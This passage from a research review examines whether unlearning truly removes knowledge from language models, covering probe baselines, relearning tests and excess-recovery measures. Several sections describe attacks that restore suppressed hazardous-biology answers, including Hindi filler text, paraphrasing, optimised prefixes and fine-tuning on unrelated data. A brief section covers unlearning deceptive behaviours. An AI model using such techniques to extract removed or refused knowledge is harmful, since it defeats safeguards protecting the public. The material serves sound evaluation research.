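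However, the options-only control can overcorrect, because a high score without the question can include some real knowledge. A model that has knowledge of the subject may identify which option is a true statement, or infer the missing question from the four answers. Running the same control on a model that is fluent but lacks knowledge of the subject would help to separate this knowledge from cues in the options.

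The last control is a set of questions about facts that no model was taught. For TOFU, a researcher could invent extra authors with the same procedure and leave them out of all fine-tuning. For WMDP, the questions could cover findings published after the model's training data end. A probe trained on the ordinary questions should score at chance on these, and any accuracy above chance measures how much the clues in the questions help. This is worth checking because OLMo 2 7B scored above baseline in LUMOS on events after its release. The extra questions must be written by the same process as the originals, or they will contain different clues.

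### An example with image classifiers

The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about an unlearning method. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) used seven methods to make an image classifier forget airplanes, one of the ten classes of small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. They also retrained the classifier without airplanes. They then froze each model and fitted a linear probe to the hidden states just before its output layer, using all ten classes and their original labels.

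The probe identified 98.2% of the airplanes from the original model's hidden states and 45.1% from the retrained model's. The second figure is well above the 10% expected from guessing because the probe itself was trained on labelled airplanes and could use features the retrained model had learned for other classes, such as shapes and backgrounds.

SCRUB, one of the unlearning methods, left the probe with an accuracy of 46.0%. Compared with 10%, that looks like a substantial leak. Compared with the retrained model, it is almost nothing. A simple way to express this is to place each model on a scale between the two references:

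(unlearned − retrained) / (original − retrained).

A score of 0 means the probe's accuracy matches its accuracy on the retrained model, and 1 means it matches its accuracy on the original. SCRUB scores (46.0 − 45.1) / (98.2 − 45.1), or 0.02. SSD, another method, left the probe at 70.2% and scores 0.47. Both unlearned models had zero output accuracy on airplanes. The table gives scaled scores for some of the models, along with the probe's accuracy on the nine retained classes.

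| Model | Output accuracy on airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Scaled score | Probe accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 1 | 98.1% |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0 | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.02 | 98.1% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 0.17 | 23.9% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.47 | 97.4% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.56 | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 0.72 | 98.1% |

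The last column is needed because a method can get a good scaled score by damaging the hidden states in general. UNSIR scored 0.17 this way, since the probe could barely identify the other classes either.

The score is less reliable when the two reference accuracies are close together. Here they are 53 points apart, so an error of two points in a probe's accuracy changes the score by 0.04. If the original model scored 40% and the retrained model 35%, the same error would change it by 0.4. A retrained model's accuracy also varies with its random seed, so SCRUB's score of 0.02 may be indistinguishable from zero.

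A good scaled score did not mean the knowledge was hard to recover. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned the models on five airplane images and counted how many passes through those images it took to reach 90% accuracy on new airplanes. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD needed 25 to 35 passes, and SCRUB needed only four or five. Amnesiac never reached 90% in three runs, despite its scaled score of 0.56.

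SCRUB recovered quickly, but by then the model could no longer recognise any of the other classes. The disagreement also appears with another method, POUR-D, which had the same probe accuracy as SSD and recovered in 15 or 16 passes in the two runs out of three that succeeded. A few runs on one image classifier are weak evidence about language models, but they do show that a probe with a sound baseline can still rank models differently from relearning.

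### When retraining keeps the features

A retrained model is a good reference for missing knowledge only if the model it started from lacked that knowledge too. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with an image model pretrained on a large general collection and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. To make a reference model without birds, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on only the other nine classes, and the resulting model had zero accuracy on birds.

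Jang and colleagues then tested whether editing hidden states could restore the class. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once, to find the features that responded to birds. They moved those features towards their values in the original model, amplifying the change tenfold, and ran the remaining layers. Editing one middle layer this way raised accuracy on birds from zero to 99.6%. They concluded that the retrained model had inherited its bird features from pretraining.

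Some of that recovery may be due to the edit itself, because the inserted values came from a model that knew the class. But the retrained model's later layers must have been able to use those values. The same edit restored nothing in a model whose layers had been reset during unlearning. Yong and colleagues' retrained models also began from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related set of images, which may have contributed to the 45.1%.

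How much this matters for language models depends on which facts are being unlearned. Pretraining cannot have supplied the biographies of TOFU's invented authors, though it can supply general associations, such as which country a surname suggests, and the retain-only baseline rightly includes these. If the forget set covers real people or hazardous biology, a reference model made by fine-tuning the pretrained model again without that set would keep whatever it had learned in pretraining. A probe could then find the answers in the reference model too, and an unlearned model that still held them would get a scaled score near zero.

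### When a probe beats the model's own answers

Even a well-controlled probe can outscore the model for reasons other than unlearning, so researchers can mistake the gap for evidence that unlearning suppressed correct answers. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) found such gaps in models that had not been unlearned. It trained linear probes to predict the correct option from the hidden state just before the model gives its answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.7% correctly and the probe 76.3%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 58.8% and 80.1%. Llama's gap was larger on a set of questions about age stereotypes, at 29.3 points.

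Park and colleagues suggest that the models encode the right answer but override it with a preference for definite answers. The correct answer to around half of the stereotype questions is "undetermined". Llama chose it 13–27% of the time across the two sets, and the probes chose it 38–51% of the time. But the probes' training labels showed how often that option was right, so some of the gap could reflect what the probes learned about the benchmark.

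The gap between probe and model almost disappears on most tests of factual knowledge. The probes beat both models by only 0.2 points on the science questions in MMLU, and did no better than the models on medical research questions. WMDP's questions are closer to these than to TruthfulQA's, so a 20-point gap on WMDP after unlearning would be hard to explain as normal. Park and colleagues did not test WMDP, but a researcher can easily measure the gap on the original model first. For example, if the original model scores 64% and its probe 66%, while the unlearned model scores 31% and its probe 50%, the gap has grown from 2 points to 19. Only the extra 17 points could be due to unlearning.

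### Which controls have unlearning studies used?

Controls are most needed when a probe's score is high. Li and colleagues compared their WMDP probes with chance, and the scores after RMU were so close to chance that clues in the questions or memorising by the probe could have added little accuracy.

The baseline matters more for Reisizadeh and colleagues, who report that trained decoders can recover answers from the hidden states of unlearned models. They mainly compare their results with the original model and with each unlearned model's own output. For TOFU, they train the decoder on 80% of the 400 question-answer pairs about 20 authors and test it on the rest. If the pairs are split at random, the decoder sees about 16 answers on a typical author before being tested on the other four. Training the same decoder on a retain-only model would show how much those 16 answers reveal about the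 other four.

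## What have linear probes found in unlearned language models?

Linear probes have found supposedly forgotten answers in some unlearned language models and almost nothing in others. The result seems to depend mainly on the unlearning method, although the studies also differ in their questions and in what their probes predict.

### The first results

One of the earliest results concerns the Harry Potter model, which Eldan and Russinovich made in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text in which generic words replaced terms specific to the books. GPT-4 graded the models' completions for knowledge of the books, and the unlearned model scored 77% lower than the original.

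*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* used GPT-4 to create 1,239 two-option trivia questions about the books, each with an easy and a hard version. In the hard version, the wrong answer was more plausible and more closely related to Harry Potter. The study fitted a supervised linear probe to the last token's hidden state at every layer of both models, alongside the unsupervised probes from contrast-consistent search.

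On the easy questions, the supervised probes were about as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original, and on both they were clearly more accurate than the original model's own answers. On the hard questions, these probes were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model than on the original, but still more accurate than the original model's answers. The unsupervised probes also did well on the easy questions, but on the hard ones they barely matched the models' own answers.

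However, a differently worded test would have revealed most of this knowledge without probes. When the unlearned model only had to choose between A and B, it did nearly as well as the original, and on short-answer trivia it did better. Its training had discouraged the vocabulary of the books, which isn't needed to choose a letter. The easy questions are also weak evidence because a probe may be able to reject an implausible answer without knowing the books.

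Zhang, Choshen and Andreas studied skills instead of facts. They took 21 tasks, such as judging grammar or answering science questions, and reduced each to a choice between two options. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the correct answers, then trained it further on answers picked at random. They stopped this second stage when test accuracy fell below 50%, or after 100 passes through the data. Given a question and an answer, their probe classified the answer as correct or incorrect. They fitted it before any fine-tuning, again after training on the correct answers, and again after training on the random ones, and its accuracy barely changed.

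This is unsurprising for some tasks, because the model had not lost the skill. After training on random answers, it still answered 86% of one set of easy science questions correctly. On other tasks, including a grammar test and a harder set of science questions, its accuracy fell to 50%, and the probes still worked. But they had worked about as well on the pretrained model, before it was fine-tuned on the task, so they may have been learning the task themselves from general features of language and up to 1,000 labelled examples.

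Li and colleagues got the opposite result on WMDP, where their probes for the correct letter stayed near chance after RMU. The first version of their paper, from March 2024, tested an earlier method called CUT. This method pushed hidden states on hazardous text along the difference between two prompts, one telling the model it was a novice in the subject and the other telling it that it was an expert. Probe accuracy after CUT was also only slightly above chance for both biology and cybersecurity, on Zephyr-7B and the larger Yi-34B.

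Li and colleagues took the probe results as a sign of real removal, but they concede elsewhere in the paper that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Deeb and Roger's fine-tuning results support the more cautious interpretation.

### A prompt that brings the answers back

A second method that defeats probes is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, introduced as an alternative to RMU. ELM uses the original model's own sense of what an expert would write. For a passage on a dangerous subject, the original model computes the probability of the text twice, once after a prefix that describes an expert author and once after a prefix that describes a novice. The target for the unlearned model is proportional to

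original probability × (probability as novice / probability as expert)^η,

where η sets the strength of the change. Text that an expert is likelier to write than a novice becomes less probable. Training then adjusts the model to match these targets through low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights. Gandikota and colleagues found that the method worked best with adapters in the early layers.

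"Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models" repeated Li and colleagues' probe test on Zephyr-7B and found low accuracy at every layer after both ELM and RMU. Probes could still recover some answers, especially in cybersecurity, after representation noising (RepNoise), which trains hidden states on harmful text to resemble random noise. The model's cybersecurity score had fallen only from 44.3% to 37.7% after RepNoise, so the probes and the output agreed there too.

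In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the prompt could recover the answers. Their tests covered eight unlearning methods and three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3). They rewrote the WMDP biology questions as poems and conversations, translated them, removed the technical terms, and put irrelevant text in front of them.

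One of these changes was to put a few paragraphs of Hindi placeholder text, which contained no biology, before the English question. This raised the accuracy of the ELM version of Zephyr-7B from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5% without the filler, so the Hindi text restored about three quarters of the accuracy that ELM had removed. English and Latin filler raised accuracy to about 40%. Translating the whole question into Hindi did not help, but this may be because Zephyr-7B is worse at answering questions in Hindi.

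Jang and colleagues fitted probes at each layer of the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU and ELM versions, with and without the Hindi filler. After RMU, the probes detected nothing meaningful. With the filler, the ELM model's probes became accurate, and so did its answers. Gandikota and colleagues had found that probe accuracy for ELM was near chance throughout the network on ordinary prompts. That result would have suggested that little knowledge would return, so the probes failed to predict this recovery. They detected the answers only with a prompt that also let the model give them.

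The RMU model is a partial control. Its probes stayed near chance on the same questions with the same filler, so clues in the wording cannot easily explain the high accuracy on ELM, unless RMU also made those clues undecodable.

The next table shows how the filler affected Llama-3-8B-Instruct after each of the eight methods was applied to it. TAR trains a model to resist tampering with its weights, representation rerouting redirects hidden states on harmful text, and latent adversarial training disturbs hidden states during training to make the model more robust. PB&J stands for "PullBack & proJect". The last column gives accuracy on a 100-question sample of MMLU, a measure of general knowledge.

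| Method | WMDP biology, original wording | WMDP biology, Hindi filler | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 53.3% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0% | 27.7% | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 49.6% |
| Gradient difference | 27.4% | 24.8% | 45.6% |
| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.2% | 61.2% |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4% | 32.3% | 58.5% |
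| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.7% | 37.2% |

Only ELM gained more than four points. Hindi filler also raised ELM's accuracy from 28.9% to 47.2% on Mistral-7B and from 34.5% to 59.2% on Llama-3-8B, so the weakness was not specific to one checkpoint. The filler may have had less effect on some of the other methods because they had damaged the model more generally. RepNoise, for example, has by far the lowest general-knowledge score. Jang and colleagues ran probes only on Zephyr-7B, so their study has no probe results to compare with these scores for six of the eight methods.

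Their results for RMU also show that a model can average near chance and still know some of the answers. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B gave a valid letter on only 37% of the original questions, or about 470 of them. About 39% of those letters were correct, which is around seven standard errors above chance. On the remaining questions, the letter with the highest logit was correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing. RMU had probably disrupted the model less on the questions it answered with a valid letter. A probe with the same pattern of success would average about 30%, which a researcher might describe as slightly above chance even though the model still had some knowledge of about a third of the questions.

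### Knowledge that a model refuses to share

Refusal training is a useful comparison with unlearning because it is meant to change only which questions a model answers. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) probed three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Yi-6B-Chat) for figures that the models tend to refuse to give, such as the average IQ of a country or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Many of these figures have no reliable true value, so the researchers trained the probes to predict the answers the models gave when jailbroken.

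The researchers took hidden states from a harmless prompt, "This document describes" followed by the name of the country or occupation. At each layer, they fitted a linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They reported the correlation between the best layer's predictions and the jailbroken answers on held-out examples. For the larger Gemma model, correlations were typically around 0.7 and sometimes above 0.9. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounts for about half of the variation in the answers. The two smaller models had lower correlations, though many were around 0.6.

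These probes needed the jailbroken answers as labels, so they could not have served as a warning before the jailbreak. In a second experiment that comes closer to prediction, Shrivastava and Holtzman trained probes on the base models, which had not been through chat training and answered the questions without a jailbreak, and applied them unchanged to the chat models' hidden states. For many questions about countries and occupations, these probes predicted the chat models' jailbroken answers about as well as probes trained directly on the chat models, but they often failed for political figures and invented names.

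The successful transfers suggest that chat training left much of the original representation in place. But a probe could also predict a country's figures from something more general, such as its wealth, which the model represents for many other purposes. The jailbreaks may also influence the answers. Most correlations rose by more than 0.1 when the researchers took hidden states from the jailbreak prompt with worked examples instead of the harmless prompt. The researchers suggest that the models may partly be making up answers in response to the prompt.

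### Other methods

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used probes to decide which layers to edit. They worked with facts about 1,567 athletes, each of whom played one of three sports. In Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, they looked for the layers where a probe's accuracy at naming the athlete's sport rose sharply, and took these to be where the model looks up the fact. They then trained only the MLPs (the parts that process each token separately) in those layers to associate the athlete with a different sport.

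For comparison, they edited whole models and parts chosen for their effect on the output. Probes showed that editing the fact-lookup layers shifted the hidden states towards the new sport more than the other edits did. Multiple-choice questions and relearning also recovered less of the old knowledge from these models. This is some evidence that a change in probe results can accompany less recovery. However, the researchers had used probes to choose the layers, so the edit targeted the same representation that the later probes measured. A low probe score for the old answer may also mean something different here than after RMU, because this edit taught the model a new answer and RMU does not.

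Probe accuracy can depend on the length of training as well as the method. In the artificial-grammar experiments of *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuning quickly suppressed the deleted rules in the model's output, while the hidden states changed slowly. An early checkpoint from such a run could have the same output as a later one but higher probe accuracy.

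Some high probe scores have little to do with whether knowledge survives. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) applied unlearning to two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, then trained probes to distinguish two prompt conditions. The probes were 93–99% accurate after unlearning, compared with 99% before, and the paper presents this as a sign that the removal is shallow. But a model that had lost the behaviour could still represent the difference between two kinds of prompt. Another probe, meant to predict the items on which the original model would give in and show the behaviour, was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on R1. The paper therefore leaves open whether the model still represents the tendency to give in.

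### The pattern by method

The table groups the results by the way each method changes the model. Refusal training is included for comparison, although it is not unlearning.

| Type of method | Models probed | What the probe predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on rewritten text | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Correct option of two | Same as the original on easy questions, slightly lower on hard ones |
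| Fine-tuning on random answers | Llama-2-7B | Whether an answer is correct | Almost unchanged |
| Steering hidden states (CUT, RMU) | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B | Correct letter of four | Near chance |
| Adding noise to hidden states (RepNoise) | Zephyr-7B | Correct letter of four | Some answers decodable |
| Lowering the probability of expert text (ELM) | Zephyr-7B | Correct letter of four | Near chance on ordinary prompts, high with Hindi filler |
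| Editing the fact-lookup layers | Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B | Athlete's sport | Shifted towards the new answer |
| Refusal training | Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Yi-6B-Chat | Number given under a jailbreak | Often strongly correlated |

Training on outputs does not always leave answers decodable. ELM trains on output probabilities, yet probes still fail on ordinary prompts. Where a method changes the network may matter more than whether it trains on outputs or hidden states. ELM works through the early layers, and the fact-lookup edits act where the model retrieves the answer, so both can interfere before the answer has formed. Too few methods have probe results to separate this explanation from others.

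The methods were also tested on different kinds of questions. The two kinds of fine-tuning that left answers decodable were tested with two-option questions, while the methods that left probe accuracy near chance were tested with four-option questions about hazardous knowledge. Neither test covers free-text answers, which Reisizadeh and colleagues study with trained decoders. A fairer comparison would run the same probe on the same questions after every method. Gandikota and colleagues came closest, with three methods on Zephyr-7B.

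Three studies report near-chance results for RMU, but all three used Zephyr-7B, and the ELM probe results come only from that model. None of these studies fitted a linear probe to a model unlearned with NPO or gradient difference, two of the standard methods. In all of them, the knowledge or skill came at least partly from pretraining, so there was no retain-only model for comparison. Most tested only one or two checkpoints per method, too few to show whether checkpoints with higher probe accuracy recover more.

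## How is recovery measured?

Researchers measure recovery by fine-tuning the unlearned model on some forgotten facts and testing it on others, by fine-tuning it on unrelated data, or by changing the prompt without changing the weights. The same checkpoint can look thoroughly unlearned on one of these tests and barely unlearned on another.

### Relearning some facts and testing others

In the simplest relearning test, researchers fine-tune a model on forgotten facts and then test it on those same facts. Because the fine-tuning data contain the answers, even a model that had lost the facts completely would pass, so a high score would show only that the model can learn. Some researchers instead count the steps it takes to relearn, since a model should relearn facts faster if it still holds them. Deeb and Roger object that a step count has no reliable baseline, so nobody can tell whether 50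 steps is fast or slow.

One test of recovery randomly splits the facts the model was meant to forget into two groups, T and V. An attacker who has the unlearned weights and the facts in T tries to recover the facts in V. In the attack called retraining on T, the attacker fine-tunes the model on T, and recovery is the model's accuracy on V afterwards.

The facts in T and V have to be independent, so that knowing T would not help in guessing V. Retraining on T can still recover the facts in V if unlearning gave the model a general tendency to answer badly on the subject, because training it to answer some questions correctly weakens that tendency for the rest. According to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, fine-tuning should make the model "try" to answer, but accuracy on held-out facts should stay low if the information is gone.

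Deeb and Roger used four forget sets: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects, a filtered version of WMDP, and random birth dates for invented people. WMDP needed filtering because some of its questions rely on the same piece of information and others test skills. Their strict filter kept 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. The full procedure is as follows:

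1. Divide the facts into five splits of 157. Four of them (628 facts) form T and the fifth forms V.
2. Unlearn all five splits, with the facts written as plain text. Make the unlearning as strong as possible without losing more than 5% of the model's accuracy on the retain set.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, now written as multiple-choice questions. Try six learning rates, with six passes through the data for each.
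4. Measure accuracy on V after every pass and keep the best result. Repeat with a different split as V and average the two.
5. Retrain the original model on T in the same way.

The recovery rate is then

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after retraining.

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format could change its score too.

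Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on random incorrect answers. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, so most of the information was still in the weights. For the birth dates, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. TOFU's facts also come from fine-tuning, so methods may look more robust on TOFU than they would on pretrained knowledge.

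The recovery rate includes answers that are right by chance. If the original model scores 80% after retraining, a model that only guesses among four options has a recovery rate of 25/80, or 31%. A rate below 35% can therefore mean almost no recovery. Subtracting 25 points from both scores corrects for this. Here, it would turn a rate of 88% into 83%.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, because retraining on T would then leave the facts in V hidden. The attacker may also have chosen poor training settings. RepNoise aims to make fine-tuning harder, but after a longer search over learning rates and training lengths, the fine-tuned RepNoise model did as well on V as the fine-tuned original model.

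In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) held back single facts about an author instead. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten TOFU authors, then fine-tuned it on forget-set answers that left out one chosen book by each author. After fine-tuning on text that named only "Promise by the Seine", for example, the model could again name the same author's "Le Petit Sultan". This worked more than 70% of the time on lightly unlearned checkpoints and less often on those with more unlearning.

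*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces an unlearning method called JensUn and reports that fine-tuning on part of the forget set afterwards restored little of the rest. Testing a predictor requires cases of limited recovery like this, because if every checkpoint recovered fully, there would be no differences to predict.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

Fine-tuning data unrelated to the forget set are unlikely to teach the model the forgotten answers. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Łucki and colleagues in which an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set. The original model scored 64.4%.

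A 2026 experiment used data even further from biology. The researcher fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. In the table, ILU is an addition to RMU or NPO meant to make unlearning survive later fine-tuning. IDK+AP is a refusal-style method that also trains the model to preserve its other answers.

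| Method | WMDP biology before | WMDP biology after | Lost accuracy regained | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 92% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 61% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 48% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 37% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 59% | 24.9% | 54.7% |
| IDK+AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 14% | 47.3% | 41.1% |

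After fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, which contain no biology, the RMU model regained nearly all its lost biology accuracy, even though its general knowledge fell slightly. The gradient difference model's biology accuracy also rose a lot, but so did its MMLU score, from chance to 54.7%. Unlearning had damaged this model so badly that it could not answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. Fine-tuning repaired that general ability, so the biology gain could be a side effect. A loss of general ability may have hidden some of the IDK+AP model's recovery.

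*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using both relearning and fine-tuning on unrelated data. The relearning test trained for 100 steps on the forget set. The unrelated test trained for 250 steps on arithmetic, film-review sentiment, or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Relearning generally restored more knowledge, and the methods ranked differently on the two tests. NPO resisted relearning better than RMU, but RMU held up better under unrelated fine-tuning when recovery was measured by multiple-choice accuracy.

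That last result is the opposite of the six-checkpoint experiment's, where fine-tuning on arithmetic restored much more knowledge to RMU than to NPO. The two experiments used different fine-tuning settings, and the RMU checkpoints may have differed as well. The unlearning method alone therefore predicts poorly how much knowledge will return. A study of whether probes predict recovery has to measure recovery in each checkpoint separately, with the same fine-tuning data and settings for all of them.

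### What counts as a recovered answer?

A model can become more accurate on multiple-choice questions without being able to explain its answers. In a test separate from the six-checkpoint experiment, the same researcher edited the models' activations. For questions where the edit changed the chosen answer, the researcher had the model write out a response and sorted the responses by hand. Only 40% of those sampled from the RMU model and 47% from RMU with ILU contained sound reasoning for the correct answer. The others either did not support the chosen option or contradicted it, and some were incoherent.

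Some of this incoherence was there before the edit. When the researcher sampled questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, only 60–63% of the responses had sound reasoning. The samples were small, but a similar pattern appeared in a less formal check after the arithmetic fine-tuning. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their gains in the table may reflect only a change in which answer letter scores highest.

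Feng and colleagues found that whether a model appears to recover can also depend on how researchers score its answers. One method compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, and another compares the average log-probability of the words in each option. After fine-tuning, unlearned models largely matched the original model's WMDP accuracy by the letter method but not by the word method, particularly if they had been unlearned with NPO. Recovery also tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

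They therefore recommend testing every unlearned model in several formats, including free text, because users will not ask only multiple-choice questions. Similarly, a probe trained to predict the letter of an answer may predict recovery on multiple-choice questions but be poor at predicting whether the model can write the answer out.

### Changing the prompt

Prompt tests leave the weights unchanged, so they measure what a user could get from the model without fine-tuning it. Even a small change to the prompt can matter, as with the Hindi filler that brought back ELM's answers. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods and the metrics used to judge them, cites work by Doshi and Stickland in which simple paraphrasing raised unlearned models' scores tenfold.

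*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests prompts more systematically, with a benchmark of 174 languages. It unlearns facts using text in a few source languages and asks about them in the others. Before comparing methods, it equalizes how much each forgets in the source languages, so that a method doesn't appear to leave more knowledge accessible just because it unlearned less. It reports both the average and the largest amount of knowledge still accessible in the other languages. The largest value is closer to what a determined user could find, but with so many languages, it is also more inflated by chance than the average.

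Some prompts come from an optimiser instead of a person. Łucki and colleagues developed Enhanced GCG, which searches for a string of about 100 tokens that draws out forgotten answers when placed before any question. They optimised the string on fewer than ten examples and reached nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP biology. Feng and colleagues tested an attack of this kind and measured 53.9% accuracy when they scored the probability of each answer letter, but 26.3% when the model wrote its answers freely.

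### Can the test put knowledge in?

Feng and colleagues mainly object that a recovery test may teach the model some of the knowledge it is meant to uncover. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. Its accuracy then rose significantly on questions about other authors in the dataset. The model had never learned these facts, so it could not have been recovering them. The biographies must share patterns that help a model guess, perhaps because one language model wrote them all.

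How much a model can gain this way depends on the dataset. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen their random birth dates, the best accuracy they got on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% from guessing. Luck could account for part of the difference, since this was the best score they found.

For optimised prompts, Feng and colleagues offer an argument about capacity. Naming one of four options takes two bits of information, so naming the right option for 55% of about 1,300 questions takes

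1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The prompt is therefore large enough to store all the answers it appears to recover, but this does not show that it does. An optimiser given fewer than ten questions has no direct access to the answers to other questions unless the model supplies them.

Feng and colleagues tested whether a prompt could carry knowledge from one model to another. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test questions until it had memorised them, then optimised a prompt on that model using seven questions. Adding this prompt before the questions raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not memorised the answers, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prompt carried knowledge across, but it may also have helped the original model use what it already knew.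 Repeating the optimisation on a model that had not memorised the test would help to separate the two explanations.

### Similar wording or the same subject?

Measured recovery also depends on the fine-tuning data, the number of training steps and when the model is tested. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, compared fine-tuning texts at three levels of relevance to the forgotten subject and found that more relevant text restored more knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair because the three sets of text differed in size and each model trained for a fixed number of passes, so the larger sets gave more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they gave every set the same number of steps and used the best score reached during training,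 most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared.

They then separated subject from wording. Their target was the full names of ten TOFU authors, which the model had to give when a question described an author by place and date of birth. One fine-tuning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same wording, but for authors in the retain set. They measured similarity as

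1 − (single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other / length of the longer text).

The same-wording set averaged 0.45 on this scale and the same-author set 0.23.

After all three unlearning methods tested, fine-tuning on same-wording questions about other authors restored more names than fine-tuning on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, a few steps on the other authors' names brought forgotten names back, while fine-tuning on the same authors restored none. This is surprising because only the questions about the same authors contain the missing names. An exact full name is also hard to guess, so the model is unlikely to have newly learned the names from the same-wording questions.

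Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to unlearning having mainly suppressed the stock phrases that open an answer, such as "The full name of the author is". They compared the model's loss on these phrases with its loss on the names themselves, and the loss on the phrases grew faster during unlearning. Training on the same opening for other authors then let the model produce the names again. When they unlearned from varied paraphrases instead, the two losses stayed balanced, and no names returned after 50 unlearning steps.

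Fine-tuning only on related subject matter could show little recovery even if the checkpoint still held every name. A test should therefore also include fine-tuning data in the same format as the test questions.

### Counting only the excess

The best reply to the objection about new learning is to give a retain-only model exactly the same fine-tuning. Whatever it gains must come from the fine-tuning data or from general ability, because it has no forgotten facts to recover. Excess recovery is

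(unlearned model's gain) − (retain-only model's gain).

Suppose an unlearned model rises from 30% to 60%, while a retain-only model rises from 25% to 40%. Recovery is 30 points, but only 15 of them are excess, because the retain-only model also gained 15.

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of this comparison, using image classifiers made to forget a set of unusual airplane pictures. Unlearning lowered accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, but a model retrained without the pictures stayed at 50%. With typical pictures, the unlearned models behaved much like the retrained one, because any model that has learned to recognise airplanes can recognise a typical one. High accuracy after fine-tuning was therefore evidence of hidden knowledge only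 for the unusual pictures.

*OpenUnlearning* uses a ratio instead of a difference. It fine-tunes the unlearned and retain-only models on the forget set, then divides the retain-only model's gain by the unlearned model's gain, capping the result at 1. A value of 0.5 means that the unlearned model gained twice as much. The paper excluded models from a pool of roughly 400 unlearned TOFU models if they had lost too much general ability or had not unlearned enough. For the rest, the score for word overlap with the correct answer was 0.48. The fine-tuning data can include the answers because the retain-only model provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same comparison, with equal amounts of training, to models that handle images as well as text.

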